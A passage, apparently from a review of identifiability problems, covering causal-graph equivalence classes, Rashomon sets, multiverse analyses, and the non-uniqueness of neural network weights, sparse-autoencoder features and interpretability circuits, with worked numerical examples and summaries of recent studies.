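| X₃ | X₂ | 2 |
| X₄ | X₄ | 1 |

If the arrows start at X₁, raising X₁ by 1 raises X₄ by 0.5 and X₃ by 0.25, so Y rises by 2 + 1 = 3. If they start at X₄, X₁ affects Y only through X₃. The identified set is {1, 2, 3}, so raising X₁ by 1 must raise Y by at least 1. Two graphs give the value 2, but that does not make 2 more likely, because the number of graphs that give a value is not its probability.

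Listing every graph could be infeasible with 15 or more variables, so Maathuis and colleagues also wrote a faster version that looks only at the links around X₁. The parents of X₁ could be X₂, X₄ or neither, but not both, since that would create a new collider. They proved that the faster version always finds the same distinct effects as listing every graph.

They used it on 71 samples and 4,088 genes to look for genes that affect how much vitamin B₂ a bacterium produces. The PC algorithm needs a significance level for its independence tests. At a level of 0.01, 77.5% of the genes had a single possible effect, and none had more than five. At 0.5, 98.1% had a single possible effect. The second result looks more conclusive only because the significance level changed, since the data were the same.

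IDA also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. If X and Y are the only measured variables and a hidden variable influences both, IDA lists zero and the regression coefficient as the possible effects. But the hidden variable could explain any part of the correlation, so the true effect may be neither.

Two graphs can imply the same effect but require different regressions, so sampling error makes their estimates differ slightly and look like separate possibilities. In *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class*, Guo and Perković (2020) give an algorithm that lists each distinct effect once. A modest sample may also be compatible with several equivalence classes, so in *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models*, Edgar and Battey (2026) recommend a confidence set of causal models.

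Reporting a separate confidence interval for each candidate effect is better than reporting one interval that covers them all. If the estimates in the example each have a standard error of 0.1, the separate 95% intervals are 0.8 to 1.2, 1.8 to 2.2 and 2.8 to 3.2. With 100 times as much data, they shrink to a tenth of their width, but a single interval would still have to stretch from about 1 to 3. Zhao (2026) proves in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* that the separate intervals together contain the true effect at least 95% of the time, provided the true graph is among the candidates. Picking one graph from the data and reporting only its interval does not have this guarantee.

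### Models that predict almost equally well

Predictive models rarely tie exactly, but many can be nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a *Rashomon set* as all the models f in a chosen class that satisfy

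loss(f) ≤ loss(reference model) + ε

where the loss measures prediction error and ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the reference model is wrong 30% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

For small, simple models, a computer can list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to do this for decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. It scores a tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each endpoint, or *leaf*. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best tree has four leaves and a 30% error rate, for a score of 0.34. With a tolerance of 5%, the set contains every tree with a score of 0.357 or less.

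The program builds trees piece by piece. If the finished part of a four-leaf tree already misclassifies 32% of the cases, the tree's score will be at least 0.36 even if the rest makes no errors. The program can therefore discard that tree and every tree that would grow from it. Discarding trees this way matters because ten yes-or-no features and four levels of questions allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees. The set can still be enormous, and for one dataset of criminal records, a 15% tolerance admitted 10¹² trees.

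Training a model many times is a poor substitute for this search. On one dataset, a method that samples trees found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, while the full search found about 100 million in the Rashomon set. Most of the trees that Xin and colleagues got from sampling and retraining were not accurate enough to belong to the set.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, sped up the search by quickly estimating how well each partial tree could turn out. One dataset took 35 seconds, compared with about 34 hours for an exact method. Because the estimate is sometimes too pessimistic, the program can miss trees that belong in the set, though every tree it returns does belong. On each dataset where they could check, it found at least 98% of the trees on average.

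These programs accept only yes-or-no features, so the analyst must first turn a variable such as age into questions like "over 30?". *ArborEnum* (2026) describes a method that works with continuous features directly and shows that coarse cut-offs can hide good trees and important variables.

### The least and most that good models rely on a variable

A variable can be essential to one accurate model and irrelevant to another. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's *reliance* on a variable by scrambling that variable's values across cases and dividing the new loss by the original loss. A reliance of 1 means scrambling doesn't change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the models in the Rashomon set.

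For example, suppose two thermometers always agree, and we predict a quantity that equals their reading plus noise, where the reading and the noise each have variance 1. A model can put any weight w from 0 to 1 on the first thermometer and 1 − w on the second, and its squared-error loss will be 1. Scrambling the first thermometer's readings raises the loss to 1 + 2w², so reliance on that thermometer ranges from 1 to 3 across these models. Reliance on the second has the same range.

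However, every accurate model must use at least one of the thermometers. If we scramble them together, the loss is 3 for every value of w. Reporting the two ranges separately hides this, just as separate bounds on two parts of a distribution can allow impossible combinations.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The formula is secret, so they trained models to predict the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set ε to 10% of the loss they had estimated by cross-validation:

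| Variables scrambled | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, earlier offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every good model in the class relied more on age, earlier offences and the type of charge than on race and sex. This finding is slightly weaker after allowing for sampling error, because the confidence intervals overlap. Applying the ranges to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one good model in the class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

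Once a program has listed all the good decision trees, it can compute the range exactly by checking each one. A similar range could also describe the importance of a neural network's component, but Fisher and colleagues left the computation for such networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) warns that the ranges may change noticeably with a new sample.

### Rerunning a study under every defensible choice

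Even with one dataset and one question, analysts make many decisions, such as which outliers to remove. In a *multiverse analysis*, they repeat the analysis under every reasonable combination of these decisions. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the term to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 that researchers vary how they process the data. The closely related *specification curve*, from Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices that produced each one below it.

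Three rules for outliers, two outcome measures and four sets of control variables give 24 possible analyses. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) covers 960 combinations for one study in computational social science. Researchers have also begun to run multiverse analyses of circuits in neural networks.

The curve can show that a finding depends on a single decision. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports a reanalysis in which only a few combinations gave results similar to the original study's. All the original hypotheses held only when the analysts set the period length to 45 days.

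The share of analyses that find an effect does not measure the strength of the evidence, because it depends on which analyses are included. Suppose 24 analyses use two outcome measures, 12 analyses for each, and the effect appears only with one measure. Adding three near-copies of that measure raises the share from 50% to 80% (48 of 60) without adding any evidence. According to *IPMAN*, most scholars think a multiverse should be used to learn about the choices, not to estimate the effect.

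*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) stresses that all the analyses must share one estimand. For example, if X→Y→Z is the true graph, regressing Z on X gives the total effect of 0.4, and adding Y as a control gives zero. The second regression estimates a different quantity, the effect of X on Z other than through Y.

Controlling for a collider is worse, because it can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose X and Z are independent and Y = X + Z + noise, where X, Z and the noise each have variance one. Regressing Z on X correctly gives a coefficient of zero, but adding Y as a control changes the coefficient on X to −0.5. An analyst who tries every combination of controls may therefore include analyses that are wrong.

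### What membership in each set means

| Set | Why a candidate belongs | What the analyst chooses | What more data of the same kind do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov equivalence class | It implies exactly the same independences | Variables, assumptions about hidden causes and cancellation, significance level | Make the estimate of the class more reliable, but cannot choose within it |
| Rashomon set | Its loss is within the tolerance | ε, reference model, loss, model class, coding of the features | Show more precisely which models meet the tolerance |
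| Multiverse | Someone judges it defensible | The list of decisions and options | Make each estimate more precise |

Of the three kinds of set, only the equivalence class of graphs consists of observationally equivalent candidates. If the assumptions behind it hold, the class contains the true graph, and the effects its graphs allow form an identified set.

Unlike the profile likelihood intervals for the enzyme, a Rashomon set also includes models that unlimited data would show to be worse. The intervals kept every value whose total misfit was within 3.84 of the minimum. As readings accumulate, that threshold allows less extra misfit per reading, whereas ε usually stays the same. A fixed tolerance makes sense if small differences in accuracy don't matter to the user, or if no model in the class is exactly right.

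The choice of loss matters as well as the tolerance. On one of Xin and colleagues' datasets, a tree that made the same prediction for everyone scored best on ordinary accuracy. When they gave both classes equal weight, a tree with six leaves was best.

The analyses in a multiverse may all be wrong. If all 24 omit the same confounding variable, they may give nearly the same wrong answer. The range of estimates is therefore neither an outer set nor, in general, an inner set for the true effect.

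Analysts can at least show how much their own choices affect the results. Maathuis and colleagues reported their results at seven significance levels, and Fisher and colleagues plotted the reliance ranges for many values of ε. A multiverse has no single threshold to vary, so analysts should publish a list of the options they included and the ones they left out, with a reason for each.

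## Weights and features of a neural network as unidentifiable quantities

Researchers can read a neural network's weights exactly, but many other sets of weights compute the same function. A claim about the size of one weight or activation may therefore depend on which of these sets training produced. Similarly, when researchers describe activations in terms of *features*, directions that may stand for concepts, different lists of features can fit the activations about equally well.

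### Swapping and rescaling hidden units

A *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each of these small networks feeds a number x to two ReLUs, multiplies their outputs by the outgoing weights, and adds everything up together with a final constant:

| Network | Unit | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Final constant | Activation at x = 4 |
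|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −4 | 0.5 | | 12 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | | 0 |

All three compute the same function. The output is 0 until x reaches 1, rises in a straight line to 4 at x = 3, and then stays at 4.

Network B is network A with its two units swapped and rescaled. A's first unit has become B's second, with its incoming weight and bias multiplied by 4 and its outgoing weight divided by 4. A's second unit has become B's first, rescaled in the same way by a factor of ½. Any positive factor k leaves the network's output unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by k multiplies its output by k, and dividing the outgoing weight by k cancels this. A layer of m ReLU units has m! equivalent orderings, and each unit can be rescaled independently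 by any positive factor.

An activation of 3 in network A and one of 12 in network B mean the same thing, because their outgoing weights are 2 and 0.5 and both contribute 6 to the output. The size of an activation is therefore as much a convention as the loadings in factor analysis, but rescaling does not change its contribution to the output. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves a general version for deep networks, where rescaling never changes the product of the weights along a path from input to output.

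### When the function determines the weights

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for a network's function to determine its weights up to swapping units and rescaling them by positive factors. Any such theorem has to exclude networks like A and C, which compute the same function even though A's units switch on as x increases and C's switch on as x decreases. Swapping and positive rescaling cannot turn A into C, because neither can change a unit's incoming weight from 1 to −1.

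The difference matters when someone intervenes. At x = 4, setting the first unit to zero changes A's output from 4 to −2 but has no effect on C's. So someone who knew a network's output for every input might still be unable to predict the result of an ablation. Researchers who have the weights can simply run the ablation, but the result applies to this particular implementation of the function.

Weights can also be unidentifiable for simpler reasons. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can be anything. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Limited data make identification harder still, and *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies when finitely many samples are enough to identify the parameters. In network A, the inputs x = 1.5, 2 and 2.5 don't activate the second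 unit, so readings there show only that this unit is off at those points.

### Why the Fisher information matrix is singular

Network A has seven parameters, counting the final constant. Readings across the whole range of x determine five quantities: the positions of the two bends, the change of slope at each, and the constant. The Fisher information matrix therefore has rank 5 and two zero eigenvalues, one for the free scale of each unit. Swapping the units adds no zero eigenvalue because it moves the parameters to a distant point, not a nearby one. If we use only the three readings between 1 and 3, the rank falls to 2, because they determine only a slope and an intercept.

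Large trained networks also have many parameter directions in which the function changes, but only very slightly. Their measured spectra generally have a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. As in the sloppy models of systems biology, a few stiff combinations of parameters control most of the predictions.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call a model *regular* if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix has only positive eigenvalues everywhere. Any other model is *singular*, notably neural networks. Classical statistics measures a regular model's complexity as half its number of parameters. This measure overstates the complexity of a network in which many parameters can change freely.

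### A local replacement for the parameter count

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by the volume of good parameter values instead. Take all the values near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. Here are some examples with two parameters, each with its minimum at a = b = 0:

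| Loss | Rank of the Fisher matrix | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 | 1 |
| (a + b)² | 1 | ½ |
| a²b² | 0 | ½ |
| a²b⁴ | 0 | ¼ |

In the first row, the data determine both parameters, and λ is half the parameter count. In the second, the data determine only their sum. The third row is the toy model y = abx with a true slope of zero. Here the data constrain the product ab. The learning coefficient reflects this constraint, but the rank of the Fisher matrix does not, because the matrix is zero at a = b = 0.

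To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues draw random parameter values near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and compute

estimate of λ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the draws − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples. If the loss hardly rises, the network is highly degenerate. They checked the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the right answer. In an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on test images.

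*Patterning* (2026) uses the result that, if two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian posterior gives more probability to the one with the lower coefficient. The odds in its favour are roughly n raised to the difference between the coefficients, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples and coefficients of 10 and 12, they are about 10¹² to 1. Ordinary training does not draw networks from a Bayesian posterior, so these are not the odds that training will find one solution rather than the other.

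### Using degeneracy to interpret components

Researchers can also compute the local learning coefficient for a single component of a network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that used this to track how attention heads specialise during training. If the method worked reliably, it could show when and where a mechanism forms before anyone understands the mechanism.

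In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested this in Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved training checkpoints. The task was to choose the right closing bracket in nested sequences such as ( [ ] ). They used interventions to find a circuit for the task, then measured how freely the parameters of each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers could vary without changing the model's predictions.

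When the loss is quadratic, the estimate for a component is

½ × Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues μ of the component's Fisher matrix, r is the typical size of the random changes and τ sets how strongly the draws favour low loss. Three directions with τr²μ equal to 100, 1 and 0.01 contribute about 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005. The estimate therefore counts well-constrained directions without a sharp cut-off, which suits a spectrum with no clear gap. It also depends on r and τ, so a study should report both.

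Between checkpoints, changes in the sum of a component's eigenvalues correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed. These measures may help researchers decide where to look, but they can't yet replace interventions.

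Ji and colleagues also found that, at standard settings, the usual estimator's draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they did not describe the region around the trained weights. Keeping the draws close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions produced an estimate that reflected only the prior.

### Rewriting activations as features

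Individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for better units of description. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F·d_F

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. The collection of directions is called a *dictionary*. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the strengths sparse, either through a penalty or, in *TopK*, autoencoders, by keeping only the k largest. There are usually far more directions than dimensions, so the problem resembles independent component analysis with more speakers than microphones.

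Autoencoders have the same symmetries as other ReLU networks. Scaling every direction to length one removes the free scales, and pairing each direction with its closest counterpart makes the comparison independent of their order. Most comparisons count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. This is a loose standard, but random directions in 768 dimensions almost never come that close.

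### How far different random seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. For the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with 32,000 features shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Autoencoders with more features shared a smaller fraction of them, and longer training increased the fraction shared.

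Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These figures are not directly comparable with the previous ones, partly because Paulo and Belrose also required each feature's encoder weights to match.

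The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed. Some of the instability also comes from the type of autoencoder. An autoencoder that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature explained as much of the variance as a TopK version (90.2%), but only 4% of its features were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK.

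The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs recovered similar planes. As in factor analysis, the data determined the subspace better than the axes within it. This may not explain every unstable feature in GPT-2, but it is a reason to report the subspace when the individual directions are not reproducible.

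Readable explanations cannot replace this kind of check. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic scoring still rated some of the features as easy to explain, but few of them reappeared across seeds.

### How far different sizes agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in a larger autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of a smaller one. When they added the larger autoencoder's features to the smaller one individually, 628 of the 657 unmatched features reduced the reconstruction error, while most of the matched ones increased it because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

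Later papers, including Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), often describe this as about a third of the larger autoencoder's features, but the actual proportion is 43%. The lower figure may come from *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, which gives 35% in its introduction but also reports the count of 657.

This result shows that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but it doesn't rule out a correct list of features. If the 768 features were the first half of a list of 1,536, half of the larger dictionary would be missing from the smaller one. When the dictionaries were the same size, 94% of features had a match, although these autoencoders used a sparsity penalty, which gives more stable results than TopK.

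Leask and colleagues' stronger argument against a single list is that features can merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two to describe a blue square, but a dictionary of nine could have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, so training may produce it even if the model handles colour and shape separately. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

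Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested whether the features of small dictionaries reappear in larger ones. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity.

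These findings are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, because a large dictionary can keep most of a small one's features and still add many new ones. They also fit the evidence from different seeds, since the more common features were again more likely to persist. But Peng and colleagues studied only vectors that summarise whole texts, so the persistence rate may differ for activations inside a language model.

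### Conditions that would make features identifiable

Peng and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, and the directions are distinct enough for each one's strength to be recoverable. Suppose also that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Then no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active features per input, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K for some inputs.

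The condition on strengths rules out the "blue square" problem. One direction could replace both blue and square if they always had equal strength, but not if some inputs were twice as blue as they were square. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result that also covers dictionaries with more features than dimensions and does not require knowing the number of features.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability in a way that researchers can check without knowing the true features. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same feature directions and strengths, apart from order and sign. Both must match because, as they prove, some dictionaries allow different sets of active features to reconstruct the data equally well. They also prove that an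 autoencoder is identifiable in this sense if its reconstruction error is low, features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, and enough different combinations of features occur.

They then changed the standard TopK design to meet these conditions and compared pairs of runs. In the table, the first number is the average similarity of matched directions, and the second is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

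| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 |
| Also a penalty on overlapping directions and a more powerful encoder | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 |

The full set of changes almost solved the problem on artificial data, where a true dictionary existed. On Pythia it gave the lowest reconstruction error but no more agreement than the standard design. Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of optimising the autoencoder. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a fixed list of directions, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

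A different kind of data can help, as it did in nonlinear independent component analysis. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe autoencoders trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under the method's assumptions, the concepts that vary are identifiable up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

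### Which tools carry over

The treatment of exact symmetries applies to networks almost unchanged. The rank test does too, except at singular points like a = b = 0 in the toy model, where the learning coefficient is a better guide. Standard errors can't be computed from the inverse of the Fisher matrix, because the matrix is singular and has no inverse. Profiling individual weights doesn't help either, since a ReLU's outgoing weight can always compensate for a change in the scale of its incoming weights.

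Retraining from new seeds is the closest thing to exploring the set of good fits for features, but it finds only part of that set, just as sampling missed nearly all the good decision trees in the study by Xin and colleagues. Even a feature that reappears in each of 95 further runs could be absent from an equally accurate dictionary that this training method never finds.

The uniqueness theorems can't fill this gap because they assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and whether they are is part of what researchers want to find out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can return a reconstruction even when its assumptions are false, and that a wider dictionary only supplies more candidate directions. To claim that a model uses a particular feature, researchers therefore need evidence from interventions on the model, as well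 as a measure of how often the feature reappears across seeds and dictionary sizes.

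## How often different circuits explain the same behaviour

Training a sparse autoencoder again with a new random seed changes many of its features, and searching for a circuit again can change most of its connections. Researchers have now measured this in networks ranging from seven neurons to 2.8 billion parameters. They agree that one behaviour can have many circuits, but disagree about what the differences between them mean. There are several possible causes:

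| Cause | What it means | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| True multiplicity | Contradictory explanations pass every test the researchers allow | The explanations still tie after the researchers have checked every input |
| Redundancy | The network contains several routes to the answer | Removing one route leaves another that works |
| Estimation noise | The search used too few prompts | The circuit changes with the sample of prompts, but less as the sample grows |
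| Loose criteria | The tests admit circuits that the intact network does not use | A stricter test rejects them |

### A network small enough to check completely

The clearest evidence that different circuits really can explain the same behaviour comes from Méloux and colleagues. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

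Next, they looked for logic gates that each neuron might represent. Exclusive-or can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a neuron that detects "A or B" fits only the first description. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings consistent with their activations, or 45,543 across all circuits.

These counts are high partly because the criteria were loose. A circuit did not have to be minimal, so two of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing. With four possible inputs, a neuron has only about four typical activations, and there may be several ways to divide them into 0s and 1s. If each of six neurons had three such ways, there would be 729 readings.

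However, a stricter test did not remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match only if replacing the neurons' activations with values from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the network, 159 in total, so even interventions inside the network could not show which algorithm it used.

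Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the counts, which suggests that spare capacity is one reason there are so many explanations.

All these networks are tiny, and checking every circuit soon becomes impossible as networks grow. In an image classifier that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers could list circuits only in the last few layers, which had at most three neurons each, and they found 3,209.

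### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their main task was *indirect object identification*, or completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to". They put an adjustable switch on each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and searched for a small set that ranked the right name higher when all the others were set to zero, and whose removal made the rest of the model fail. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

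The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name higher in every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits scored between 91% and 100% and shared 5% to 11% of their connections.

The researchers then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Even without the penalty, only 20 of 6,560 did. This looks more like a small core surrounded by connections that the search can swap for others, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared connections alone were enough for the model to rank the right name above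 the wrong one in over 90% of sentences.

Three of the 11 connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and a late attention head to the output. Chen and colleagues also removed them from the full model:

| Connections removed | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
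| All three | 31.2% |

The model can do without any one of these connections, but not without two of them at once. Cutting one connection already blocks the path, so the second cut must do its damage by disrupting other paths that use the same connections. The accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to favour the wrong name.

When the researchers banned all three connections, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names ("Anna and Tom" or "Tom and Anna"), the search found accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three. Whether the path is necessary therefore depends on whether we treat the two word orders as one task.

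Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their main test does not establish this, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the model set to zero, which never happens in the intact model. Tuning 32,500 switches is also a kind of training, so the search might build a working circuit from parts that the model normally uses in other ways.

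Another of their experiments, which used a different search method, suggests that loose criteria explain much of the variety. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of its connections when circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### Backup components

Chen and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2022), who found *backup* attention heads in GPT-2 small. These heads do little until someone ablates the main heads for the task, and then they take over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this kind of compensation the *hydra effect*. Several routes can also write the answer at the same time, as they did in a study of the language model Llama 2 7B cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

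If a model has two redundant routes to an answer, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes components one at a time may miss both. Restoring one of the routes in a corrupted run, however, brings the answer back. When two steps must happen in sequence, removing either one destroys the answer, but restoring only the first does not bring it back.

A search that removes connections one at a time can also give different results depending on where it starts. If two connections can replace each other, the search discards whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Chen and colleagues showed similar sensitivity in ACDC, a widely used algorithm, by changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. This order does not affect what the model computes. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared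 in all of them.

The two large GPT-2 circuits do not look like backups for each other. If they were, removing the first should leave the second working. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere with the second circuit.

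### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of a group of neurons is necessary if changing the group changes a model's answer. The experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

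This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

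Separate groups were much more common when the model's confidence was low, which Yavuz measured by the margin between its scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this result needs confirming.

Arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons can change the answer, so the 12 can be split into four separate groups that each do so. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The neurons behave the same way in both cases. The measured effects were roughly additive, so this example is fairly close to the real case.

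A group of neurons that can change an answer may not be the mechanism that normally produces it. Overwriting the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin about half as much as the matching activations did, so part of the effect came from disruption alone. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and it searched for alternative groups only among the 12 neurons selected for each question.

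### Noise from the choice of prompts

Many circuit searches estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the results, and keep the connections with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that this average is an estimate from a sample and should come with a measure of its uncertainty.

One study calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small and found that these effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. The faster approximations that researchers normally use added more noise. Redrawing the prompts at random and repeating the whole search often produced very different circuits. The experiments also covered two Llama models with about a billion parameters each.

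Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.10 and 0.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.05, so luck largely determines which connection ranks higher. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.005 and the ranking becomes fairly reliable. More prompts would not help if the two effects were exactly equal.

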